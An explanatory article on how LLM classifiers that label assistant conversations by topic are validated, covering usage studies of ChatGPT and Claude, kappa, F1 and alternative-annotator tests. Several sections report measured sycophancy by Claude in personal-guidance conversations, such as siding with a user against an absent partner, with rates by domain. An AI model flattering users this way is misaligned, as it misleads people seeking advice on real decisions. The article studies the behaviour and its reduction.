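# Validating language-model classifiers that assign assistant conversations to topic domains

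## What does a domain classifier do, and what is it used to report?

A domain classifier is a language model with written instructions to sort conversations with an AI assistant by subject, such as medicine, coding or relationships. Companies use one because there are too many conversations for staff to read, and many are private. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users. A model can label a million messages without any person seeing the text.

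Researchers use the labels to calculate two kinds of figure. A usage share is the proportion of messages or conversations that fall in a domain. For example, Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. A per-domain rate is the proportion of a domain's conversations in which the assistant behaved in a certain way. This behaviour is often sycophancy, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful.

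Chatterji and colleagues compared their 1.9% figure with a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Marc Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. They attributed the gap to his data, gathered by hand from Reddit and other websites. They also compared their 4.2% figure with a study of Claude in which about a third of work-related conversations involved coding, and pointed to differences between the two products' users. The two sources in each comparison used different taxonomies (fixed lists of domains and definitions from which labels are chosen), so some of the gap may come from the definitions.

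### From one message to a percentage

To estimate usage shares in the ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and then one message from each. They excluded users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts, so the shares do not represent all ChatGPT use.

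An internal OpenAI language model called Privacy Filter then removed personal details. With each message, the researchers included up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message is often unclear on its own. In their example, a user's message "10 more" makes sense only after an earlier request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. They also cut each message off at 5,000 characters, since long inputs can make a model's labels less consistent.

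What remained went to the labelling model, GPT-5-mini, together with the classifier prompt. The prompt lists 24 categories, each with a one-line definition and most with about five sample messages, some in French or Spanish. The model had to reply with only the name of one category. It could choose "other" for a clear request that fitted no specific category and "unclear" when it could not tell what the user wanted. The message about the angry wife is one of the prompt's own samples for relationships and personal reflection, so it almost certainly received that label.

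In the last step, the researchers counted the labelled messages, weighting them to match total traffic and grouping the 24 categories into seven topics. Relationships and personal reflection went into a topic called Self-Expression, along with small talk and role play.

The categories in this taxonomy mostly describe what the user wants done, and only some describe a subject, so a small change to the message would have changed its category. The prompt lists an apology email to a boss under personal writing. If a husband had asked ChatGPT to draft an apology to his wife, his message would probably have been labeled personal writing too, and it would have counted toward the much larger Writing topic instead of the 1.9%. That label would be correct under the prompt, and the 1.9% would mislead only a reader who took it for the share of messages that have anything to do with relationships.

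Anthropic Insights labels whole conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups free-text answers by similarity, and Claude writes a description of each group. Because two runs on the same data produce different groups, Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

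A model that must assign every conversation to a fixed category will do so even when the conversation gives no basis for choosing one. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a model that must state each user's attitude to running infers from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. Anthropic recommends offering a "not applicable" option or first filtering the conversations with another classifier. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations with Claude, used a screening question to select the 175,000 (70%) in which the user was trying to learn or understand something. It labeled only those for what the user was learning and how Claude taught it, so every percentage it reports for teaching methods is a share of those 175,000 conversations.

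### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026) uses a chain of such classifiers. The researchers began with a random sample of one million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. The filter stops heavy users from dominating the results, so the shares are closer to shares of people than to shares of traffic.

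A classifier then picked out personal guidance, which the researchers defined as conversations where people ask what they specifically should do in their own lives, typically opening with "Should I…?" Requests for facts or general opinions did not qualify. This left 37,657 conversations. Anthropic describes guidance as roughly 6% of the sample of one million, but 37,657 is 3.8% of a million and 5.9% of 639,000, so the 6% must refer to the smaller set.

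Anthropic's definition of guidance is much narrower than the word might suggest. Chatterji and colleagues put about 29% of ChatGPT messages under Practical Guidance, a topic that includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas for creative projects. Anthropic's figure is 6%, but the gap mostly reflects the different definitions and is very weak evidence of how the two products' users differ.

A domain classifier sorted the guidance conversations into nine domains: relationships, career, personal development, financial, legal, health and wellness, parenting, ethics, and spirituality. It sorted conversations that touched several domains by their most prominent topic. The nine domains covered 98% of the conversations. Health and wellness accounted for 27%, career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), a news account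 that quotes a longer report by Anthropic, lists "consumer" where Anthropic's post lists "ethics". The difference may be only a slip or a change of name, but a domain for questions about purchases would cover different conversations from one for questions about right and wrong.

Anthropic used another classifier to detect sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. In typical failures, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality.

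The 9% rate includes the two worst domains, spirituality and relationships, so it understates how much they differ from the rest. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* misreports it as the rate across the other domains. ThePrint reports that spirituality makes up less than 5% of guidance conversations and relationships three times as many, so spirituality's share must be near 4%. Given those shares, the average rate across the remaining seven domains and the few unclassified conversations is about 5%.

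The figure of 25% is a fraction whose parts come from three separate judgements:

relationship sycophancy rate = (conversations labelled guidance, relationships and sycophantic) ÷ (conversations labelled guidance and relationships)

Based on the published percentages, the 25% sycophancy rate for relationships represents about 1,100 of about 4,500 conversations. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether to turn down a promotion because her husband does not want to move. The guidance classifier must label this as a personal decision, or the conversation is excluded from the study. The domain classifier then assigns it to either career or relationships, which determines which domain's rate it counts towards. The sycophancy classifier determines whether it is counted in the numerator of that rate. An error by any of the three classifiers can change the 25%, and an error in the domain label also changes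 the rate for career.

Studies also use behaviour classifiers, which judge the assistant's conduct, to measure different things. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) scored each conversation in a subset weighted towards health, using eight single-question prompts adapted from an existing Social Sycophancy Scale. It combined the scores into measures of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, plus an overall score. Its sycophancy scores have no direct counterpart in Anthropic's study.

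Anthropic used the sycophancy rate in each domain to decide where to direct training. Spirituality had a higher rate than relationships, but relationships had the most sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total based on the published percentages. ThePrint reports that Anthropic left spirituality for later because few conversations were about it. The decision therefore depended on the domain labels for both the sycophancy rate and the size of each domain.

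Researchers at Anthropic then looked for causes. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These numbers do not quite fit the overall sycophancy rate of 9%. If users push back in about 15% of all guidance conversations, the overall rate should be about 10%, and rounding does not explain the difference. Perhaps the researchers calculated some of the figures on a different set of conversations.

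The researchers built synthetic relationship scenarios from the patterns of pushback. Claude produced two responses to each, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. To test the new models, the researchers gave them real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. It also improved in the other domains. The relationship training may have carried over, or something else in the new model may have caused the improvement. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed.

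The same labels can be used to calculate many other rates for each domain. According to ThePrint, the longer report found that 94% of legal conversations were rated high-stakes or extremely high-stakes, compared with 82% for parenting and 80% for finance, and that only 7.9% of parenting conversations contained pushback. Readers can start from figures like these to work out which kinds of advice need the most care.

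Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have miscategorised some. The researchers revised the grading prompts and checked a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. The post doesn't give the subset's size or any agreement figure, but it links to a separate appendix with more on the domains and the grading. Anthropic's June 2025 study of 131,484 emotional conversations also used classifiers validated on feedback that users had agreed to share, and its appendix includes the prompts and a manual validation (Anthropic, 2025). Those checks covered other categories, so they don't show how accurate the labels are for the nine guidance domains.

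The post calls its software only a "privacy-preserving analysis tool", which was probably Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, Anthropic cautioned that the accuracy figures in its original paper on Insights come from questions about the topic of a conversation, and that the paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. If the post did use Insights, a good score for topic labels would support its classification of conversations as being about relationships, but not its judgement that 25% of those conversations were sycophantic.

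### Measures of agreement and error

To check a domain classifier, researchers need conversations whose domain they already know, or are willing to treat as known. Usually several people read each conversation and agree on a label, called the reference label. The conversations that have both a reference label and a classifier label make up the validation sample. A label counts as correct if careful readers would choose it. Chatterji and colleagues say they treat the model's labels as the best guess a human would make, because their categories often concern the user's intention, which nobody observes directly.

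A confusion matrix counts the conversations with each combination of reference label and classifier label. For nine domains, it has nine rows and nine columns. For a single domain, it has four cells. The following invented example has 1,000 guidance conversations, of which 12% are truly about relationships, as in Anthropic's study.

| | Classifier: relationships | Classifier: another domain | Total |
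|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: relationships** | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| **Reference: another domain** | 44 | 836 | 880 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of conversations in the domain (120 of 1,000, or 12%). The classifier's tally would give 14% (140 of 1,000). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true relationship conversations that the classifier finds (96 of 120, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of all other conversations that it wrongly puts in the domain (44 of 880, or 5%). Precision is the share of conversations labelled "relationships" that belong there (96 of 140, or 69%).

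A classifier's precision depends on the mix of conversations on which it is measured. This classifier has a false-positive rate of 5% but a precision of only 69%, because other conversations outnumber relationship conversations by more than seven to one, and even a small fraction of them adds many false positives. Precision falls further as the domain gets rarer. Suppose the classifier had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on 1,000 messages, of which only 20 concerned relationships, close to the share in the ChatGPT study. It would find 16 of the 20 and wrongly add 49 others, which would reduce its precision to 25%.

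F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

In the example, the F1 score is 0.74. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all domains, so a rare domain counts as much as a common one. Simple accuracy, the share of all conversations that receive the correct label, gives common domains more weight. If spirituality made up 4% of conversations, a classifier for the nine guidance domains that never used the label "spirituality" but made no other mistakes would be 96% accurate. Its macro-F1 could not exceed eight ninths, or 0.89, because one of the nine scores would be zero. Macro-F1 is therefore better for detecting this failure, which matters to anyone interested in the 38% sycophancy rate in spirituality.

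Accuracy has another defect, which is that two raters can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose a person and a model each label half of a set of conversations "relationships". By chance, they would both apply that label to a quarter of the conversations and both apply a different one to another quarter, so expected agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which means their agreement is six tenths of the way from chance to perfect.

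The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa when one label is rare. If each rater uses "relationships" for only 12% of conversations, they would agree by chance in about 79% of cases, mostly because both would usually choose "something else", and kappa would be 0.05. For the classifier in the table, agreement with the reference labels is 93% and kappa is 0.70.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per conversation, who need not be the same people each time. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree on each conversation, averaged over all conversations. With three raters there are three pairs. All three agree if the raters are unanimous, and one agrees if they split two to one. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared proportions of the labels, pooled across raters. If three annotators are unanimous on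 70% of conversations and split two to one on the other 30%, average pairwise agreement is 80%. With two labels in equal use, expected agreement is 50%, and Fleiss' kappa is again 0.6. Researchers use it mainly to measure how far human annotators agree among themselves, since a model can hardly match a human consensus closely where humans have trouble reaching one.

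## How closely do its labels match those of human annotators?

Four published checks compare a language model's domain labels with those of human annotators. Two of them report kappa both among the annotators and between the model and the annotators. In those two, the model agreed with the annotators on broad topics about as well as they agreed with one another, or somewhat less well. The annotators often disagreed with one another.

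Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifier on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Three in-house annotators labelled each message. The reference label was the one most of them chose, and a senior annotator broke ties.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. They sorted the messages into 24 topics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. To check the model's labels, two authors separately labelled 100 English messages, then settled their disagreements to produce the reference labels.

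*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) studied requests for advice in three public collections, including WildChat and ShareChat. One author and a paid annotator labelled 100 requests without seeing the model's labels, and the researchers compared the model's labels with each person's separately.

The remaining check comes from Anthropic's study of emotional conversations and is described in its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Three raters labelled 11 conversations, discussed them until they agreed, and then independently labelled a total of 100. The labelling model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, could assign a conversation to one or more of six affective types, such as coaching or companionship, or to "other".

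| Check | Labels to choose from | Between humans | Between model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, 149 messages | 7 topics | kappa 0.47 | kappa 0.56 with the plurality label |
| Yan and colleagues, 100 messages | 24 topics | kappa 0.70 | 82.0% accuracy and 76.9% macro-F1 against the settled labels |
| Baek and colleagues, 100 requests | 7 topic groups | kappa 0.72 | kappa 0.61 with each annotator |
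| Baek and colleagues, same requests | 25 topics | kappa 0.70 | kappa 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Anthropic, 100 conversations | 6 affective types and "other" | not reported | 84.3% raw agreement |

The table cannot be used to rank the models. Yan and colleagues do not give a kappa for Llama, but if their 100 messages had the same mix of topics as the whole dataset, 82% accuracy would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.81. That would put Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, far above GPT-5-mini, a much more capable model with a kappa of 0.56. The gap almost certainly comes from how the researchers ran the checks.

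### How the design of a check changes its score

The annotators in the ShareChat check also wrote the paper, so they probably knew the taxonomy well, and they discussed every message on which they disagreed. That removes many mistakes from the reference labels. They labelled only English messages, but the classifier also labelled the roughly 38% of conversations in the dataset that are in other languages. The sample had only 100 messages, so the 95% interval around 82% accuracy runs from about 73% to 88%. Each topic had only about four messages on average, so one or two more correct labels in a rare topic could change the macro-F1 a good deal.

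Chatterji and colleagues had more messages and fewer categories, but their interval is also wide, from 0.46 to 0.65. The same annotators and model agreed much more closely when they only had to say whether a message was related to paid work, with a kappa of 0.83 between the model and the plurality and 0.66 between humans. Kappa already adjusts for there being only two options, so agreement was probably higher because the question was clearer. Several of the seven topics overlap, and a request for advice can look much like a request for information.

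The 0.56 agreement score also covers broader categories than the figures readers are most likely to quote. The 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection is the share of one narrow category, but the check scored only the seven topics. If the model had labelled a message about a marriage as small talk, the label would still have counted as correct, because both categories belong to Self-Expression. The sample of 149 messages was too small to test the narrow category well, since a 1.9% share would be only about three messages.

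The annotators also didn't see the earlier messages that GPT-5-mini read. They saw a single sentence of at most 25 words, written by a language model. Chatterji and colleagues describe this sentence as a summary of the earlier messages, but the prompt that produced it asks for the user's intent in the last message. One of the prompt's examples is "User is complaining about grandmother", which already gives an annotator most of the information needed to choose a label.

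The summary could raise the score, since all three annotators read the same interpretation. If the summarising model misread a message in the same way as GPT-5-mini, the annotators might copy the mistake, and the shared error would count as agreement. But the summary could also lower the score by leaving out a detail on which the right label depends, so that the annotators choose the wrong label when the classifier chose the right one. It is unclear which effect is larger, but asking annotators to label some of the same messages from the full conversation could settle this.

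The annotators did not see the assistant's reply, because replies are long and some require an expert to judge. GPT-5-mini did not see it either, so they had the same information, but the task is harder without the reply. The message "iPhone 15", one of the samples in the classifier prompt, could be a request for a price, a review or a comparison. The reply would show how ChatGPT understood the message, so including it would probably raise agreement, though ChatGPT can misunderstand a user. Because the reply was left out, the agreement of 0.56 is weak evidence about classifiers that read whole conversations, as Anthropic's do.

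Chatterji and colleagues chose the prompt and the model using a separate set of 46 messages, which makes the score more trustworthy. If they had revised the prompt until it did well on the 149 messages used for scoring, they would have fitted it to the quirks of those messages, and the score would have been too high.

Before their final check, Anthropic's researchers also revised their definitions in two pilot studies on WildChat until humans and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. They merged psychotherapy and counselling into one type because the two overlapped, and they allowed several topics per conversation after raters found it hard to agree on exactly the same ones. Both changes may well have been sensible, but they made agreement easier. The 84.3% agreement in the final check, which used conversations that users had shared with Anthropic, was therefore on an easier task than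 the one the researchers started with.

The 84.3% is raw agreement, so it cannot be compared with a kappa. If the raters and Claude each gave one label per conversation and spread the emotional conversations evenly over the six types, kappa would be 0.78 with half of all conversations labelled "other", but only 0.17 with 90% labelled "other". The appendix does not report how the labels were distributed. It also does not report how well the three raters agreed with each other on the 100 conversations, which would show how hard the task was.

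Baek and colleagues used the most informative design of the four, although their sample is also small. They drew roughly 14 requests from each of seven groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones. They gave annotators a written guide with rules for borderline cases and asked for a confidence rating with each label. All the requests were opening messages, so annotators didn't need a summary of earlier messages. These choices probably help explain why their annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on seven groups, while OpenAI's reached 0.47 on seven topics. But the study excluded healthcare, so its scores don't cover medical conversations.

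The annotators' kappa fell slightly, from 0.72 with 7 groups to 0.70 with 25 topics, while the model's fell from 0.61 to between 0.55 and 0.57. A difference of that size could be chance in a sample of 100, but it gives reason to doubt that a score on broad topics holds for the narrower categories within them.

### Does the model beat a human annotator?

Chatterji and colleagues describe the model's kappa of 0.56 as an improvement on the 0.47 between humans. This comparison favours the model, because the 0.56 measures its agreement with the joint verdict of three people, while the 0.47 measures agreement between one person and another. A joint verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels, so almost anyone would agree with it more often than with a single person.

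Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common labels and that each annotator independently picks the right one 84% of the time. Two annotators would agree on 73% of messages, which gives a kappa of 0.46. The majority of three annotators would be right 93% of the time. A fourth annotator with the same 84% accuracy would agree with that majority on 79% of messages, which gives a kappa of 0.59. The fourth annotator's kappa would be 0.13 higher without any difference in accuracy, and that gap is larger than the model's lead of 0.09 in the ChatGPT study.

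The example shows that 0.56 against 0.47 is no evidence that the model is better than a person. It cannot prove that the model is worse, because the real task has seven labels and real mistakes are not independent. For the question about paid work, where humans agreed at 0.66, the same calculation gives 0.77 for a fourth person. The model's 0.83 is higher, but its interval of 0.72 to 0.92 includes 0.77.

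Chatterji and colleagues also report a fairer comparison. They calculated Fleiss' kappa for the three humans alone, then again with the model as a fourth annotator. For topics, it rose from 0.46 to 0.48. Adding the model to the three human pairs creates three more, each consisting of the model and one person. If *m* is the average kappa for the new pairs, then approximately:

(3 × 0.46 + 3 × *m*) ÷ 6 = 0.48

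This gives an *m* of about 0.50, so the model agreed with a single person slightly more than another person did, by about 0.04 instead of 0.09. The intervals for the two Fleiss figures, 0.38 to 0.53 and 0.41 to 0.54, overlap almost entirely. GPT-5-mini seems to have been about as good as one of OpenAI's annotators at this task, as they performed it. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether the user seemed satisfied. Adding the model on that question lowered Fleiss' kappa from 0.13 to 0.10, and both figures are too low to be of much use.

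In the study by Baek and colleagues, two humans and the model sorted the same 100 requests into the same seven groups, and the model agreed with each human less often than the humans agreed with each other. The humans chose the same label for 76 requests, while the model matched each of them on 67. All three agreed on 57 requests and all three differed on 4. The model therefore differed from both humans on 19 requests where they agreed, matched only the first annotator on 10, and matched only the second on another 10.

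In 19 cases only the first annotator matched the second annotator's label, and in 10 cases only the model did. If the two were equally good at matching the second annotator, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so the evidence favours the human, but not strongly. Baek and colleagues describe the model as inside the range of human disagreement, but it was outside that range by the standard they set for their other labels, which is that the model should not disagree with a person more than people disagree with each other.

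They also call the human kappa of 0.72 a ceiling. A low human kappa limits what a model can score, but a model can still exceed it. In the example with annotators who are right 84% of the time, a perfect model would reach a kappa of 0.68 with one annotator and 0.86 with the majority of three, well above the 0.46 between two annotators. Human agreement is better used as a benchmark for how well a person does under the same conditions.

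### The alternative annotator test

A single kappa value is not enough to decide whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, because no particular value counts as a pass. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no answer. It sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the remaining annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

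In the earlier example of the woman deciding about a promotion, suppose two annotators label the conversation "relationships", a third labels it "career", and the model chooses "relationships". With the third annotator set aside, the model matches both of the others and the third annotator matches neither, so the model wins. With the first annotator set aside, the model and the first annotator both match the second annotator but not the third, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

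After doing this for every conversation, the researcher has two proportions for each annotator: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. A statistical test then checks whether

model's proportion > person's proportion − ε

where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the fact that models are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. They adjust for running several tests at once, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Because of the allowance, a model that is slightly worse than a person can pass. Passing justifies using the model as a substitute, and a claim that it beats people would need an ε of zero.

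The counts from Baek and colleagues allow only a rough version of the test, because they had two annotators and setting one aside leaves a single person to match instead of a group. Whichever annotator is set aside, the model did at least as well as the remaining person on 81 requests, and the person did at least as well as the model on 90. The model passes with an ε of 0.2 but fails with 0.15, because 100 requests are too few to rule out a true deficit of more than 15 percentage points. The result therefore depends on whether an author and a paid annotator count as experts or as trained workers.

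Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the time, including GPT-4o. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. A model can pass without labeling accurately. The dataset closest in form to a domain taxonomy required annotators to sort the relation between two words into 16 categories. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label on fewer than 40% of its items and still passed, because the crowd workers agreed with one another only about a third of the time. On another dataset, in which experts compared two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o failed despite matching the majority on 68% of items.

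In their simulations, a long list of categories made the test easier to pass when annotators were unreliable, because the model and the person it replaces often both agreed with none of the other annotators, and such ties count for both. They recommend using a smaller ε in that case and also reporting agreement with the majority. This advice applies to taxonomies of 24 or 25 topics if annotators agree as little as they did in the ChatGPT study.

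The test can also favour a model that overuses a common label. In ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source, humans gave the top score 89% of the time. Only Mistral 7B, a small model that gave the top score about as often, did well, even though its scores barely correlated with the human scores across the whole dataset. A domain classifier that hardly ever used the label "spirituality" could benefit in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight and testing each setting separately.

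All annotators must normally label the same items, which is impractical in a large project. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's, and compare the agreement among the three before and after. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. Chatterji and colleagues used similar logic when they added the model to the Fleiss calculation, but they added a label instead of replacing one and did not test the difference.

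Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of model and dataset with their standard prompt, and 71 passed. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the recent models they tested, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. For one image dataset with known answers, they compared the test's results with true accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the humans, and eight of these passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify a suitable replacement for human annotators, at least where each item has a right answer.

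Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a pass then means little. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement among the three annotators of OpenAI's topic labels is 0.46, well above 0.2. If GPT-5-mini's agreement with a person is roughly 0.50, replacing one annotator with the model would raise the agreement among the three to about 0.49. The model would probably pass the test, but confirming this would require the individual labels.

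### What it means when annotators disagree

Both tests treat the annotators' shared view as the target. This is sound when disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, and more annotators or better training will then bring the reference labels closer to the truth. But if a conversation belongs to two domains, it has no single true label, and adding annotators will only give a more precise estimate of how their labels divide between the two.

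The published checks contain evidence of both. Human agreement differs greatly between the studies by Chatterji and colleagues and by Baek and colleagues, which suggests that instructions and context matter a lot. Baek and colleagues' guide, for example, puts a user choosing a product for themselves in personal decisions and an abstract technical comparison in the technical group. Annotators without this rule could easily disagree about a question comparing two laptops. The rule increases agreement, but partly because annotators have learned a convention. A different guide could produce equally high agreement on different labels, and therefore different usage shares.

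Other disagreements look harder to remove. Chatterji and colleagues also had two people assign each of 100 messages to one of 332 work activities from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. For a request to write a short story, one person could choose "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and the other "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes", and neither would be wrong. Grouping the activities into broader ones did not improve agreement between the two people (Fleiss' kappa was 0.34 before and 0.33 after). The two labels for the story, for example, would still count as a disagreement because they belong to different broad groups.

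Anthropic's raters had the same difficulty with emotional conversations. A user might want advice on a colleague, coaching on promotion and help with burnout in the same conversation. When Claude could choose several types, it also labeled most conversations in every category except sexual roleplay as personal advice, an overlap that a single-label classifier would not show.

Baek and colleagues' confidence ratings help separate the two causes. On the 36 requests where the first annotator was confident, the model gave the same label 89% of the time. On the 29 where the annotator reported a near coin-flip or real ambiguity, it did so only 41% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore over requests that a person also found unclear. The researchers also say that the remaining disagreement falls where the two humans disagree, but their counts only partly support this. The model differed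 from the first annotator on 33 requests, and the two humans agreed on 19 of those. Those 19, almost a fifth of the sample, are the most likely to be plain mistakes by the model.

The ChatGPT figures contain a weaker hint of ambiguity. If human disagreement came only from independent slips, GPT-5-mini's agreement should have risen from 0.50 with a single annotator to about 0.63 with the plurality, on the assumptions of the earlier example. It rose only to 0.56. The smaller increase would make sense if many messages had two defensible labels, because when three people choose between two labels almost at random, their majority is hardly more consistent than one person's choice. But 0.63 is inside the model's interval, so chance could also explain the difference.

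Ambiguity affects usage shares even when a model agrees with the majority every time. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible model under their test always predicts the majority label. Suppose 100 similar conversations each mix career and relationships, and 60% of careful readers would label each one "career" while the rest would choose "relationships". Individual annotators would label about 60 of them "career" and 40 "relationships", but the best possible model would label all 100 "career". It would get a perfect score on the test, yet none of the conversations would be counted under "relationships".

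## Which domains does it confuse?

In the ChatGPT check, Chatterji and colleagues found that most of GPT-5-mini's mistakes were between two of the seven topics, Seeking Information and Practical Guidance. The two differ in whether the answer depends on the user. A question about Boston Marathon qualifying times is Seeking Information, because the times are the same for every runner of a given age and gender, while a request for a workout plan that suits the user's fitness is Practical Guidance.

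The classifier prompt does not follow this rule closely. "How do black holes work?" has the same answer for everyone, but the prompt lists it as a sample message for tutoring, which belongs to Practical Guidance. The prompt lists "What is regenerative agriculture?" as a sample for specific information, which belongs to Seeking Information. A question about how vaccines work could reasonably go to either topic.

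The model used Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other more often than the annotators did, and Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression less often. If it did the same on OpenAI's private data, the 29% for Practical Guidance is too high, and the 4.2% for programming (part of Technical Help) and the 1.9% for relationships (part of Self-Expression) may be too low. The evidence is weak because it comes from 149 public messages, and the missing Self-Expression messages could all be small talk or role play rather than relationships.

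In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to sort the opening messages of ShareChat and WildChat conversations into the same seven topics. One reviewer checked 600 messages without seeing the model's labels. Precision was 95% for Technical Help, 91% for Seeking Information, 90% for Multimedia, 87% for Self-Expression, 85% for Other, 83% for Practical Guidance and 82% for Writing. This fits OpenAI's result, because a model that overuses Practical Guidance should be wrong more often when it chooses that label. But if the 600 messages were spread evenly, each topic had only about 86, so an eight-point gap between two topics could be chance.

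### Coding, emotional support and medicine

The audit by Baek and colleagues gives the most detail about individual domains. In the table below, the second column shows how many of the 100 requests the model put in each group, and the next two columns show how many of those each annotator put in the same group. The counts for the second annotator follow from the published F1 scores.

| Group | Model's labels | First annotator agreed | Second annotator agreed | F1, first | F1, second |
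|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional | 14 | 13 | 14 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Technical | 14 | 12 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Creative and media | 14 | 14 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Education | 14 | 9 | 12 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Personal decisions | 16 | 9 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Information and news | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Other | 14 | 6 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The overall kappa was 0.61, but agreement ranged from nearly perfect to very low depending on the domain. When the model chose "information and news", the second annotator agreed once in 14 times.

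Technical labels were reliable in both audits that measured their precision. However, OpenAI's classifier used Technical Help less often than the annotators did, so it may be putting some technical conversations in other categories. Several parts of its prompt could cause this. "Explain how inheritance works in Java" is a sample for programming, but "Can you explain derivatives and integrals?" is one for tutoring, so a student's request for an explanation of a sorting algorithm could get either label. "Create a spreadsheet for mortgage payments" is a sample for the category of other media, which might help explain why the model overused Multimedia.

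Emotional conversations did best in the audit by Baek and colleagues, but all the requests were opening messages that asked for advice. Classification is harder when people mention their feelings while asking for something practical. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers for *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, and sorted the conversations by intent into Asking, Doing and Expressing. Expressing means the user shares views or feelings without wanting information or action. One of the two researchers then labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels.

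The classifier was right on 81% of these conversations and found 78% of those that the researcher considered Expressing. But only 35% of the conversations it labelled Expressing belonged there. Dividing sensitivity by precision shows how far a count is off:

labelled share ÷ true share = sensitivity ÷ precision = 0.78 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.2

The classifier therefore found more than twice as much Expressing as the researcher did. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain that many of the wrongly labelled conversations combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request, and they treat the classifier's share of Expressing as an upper bound. Expressing is an intent and not a subject, so the 35% does not apply to a relationships domain. But conversations that combine disclosure and request would be a problem for any classifier that must choose between, say, emotional support and career advice.

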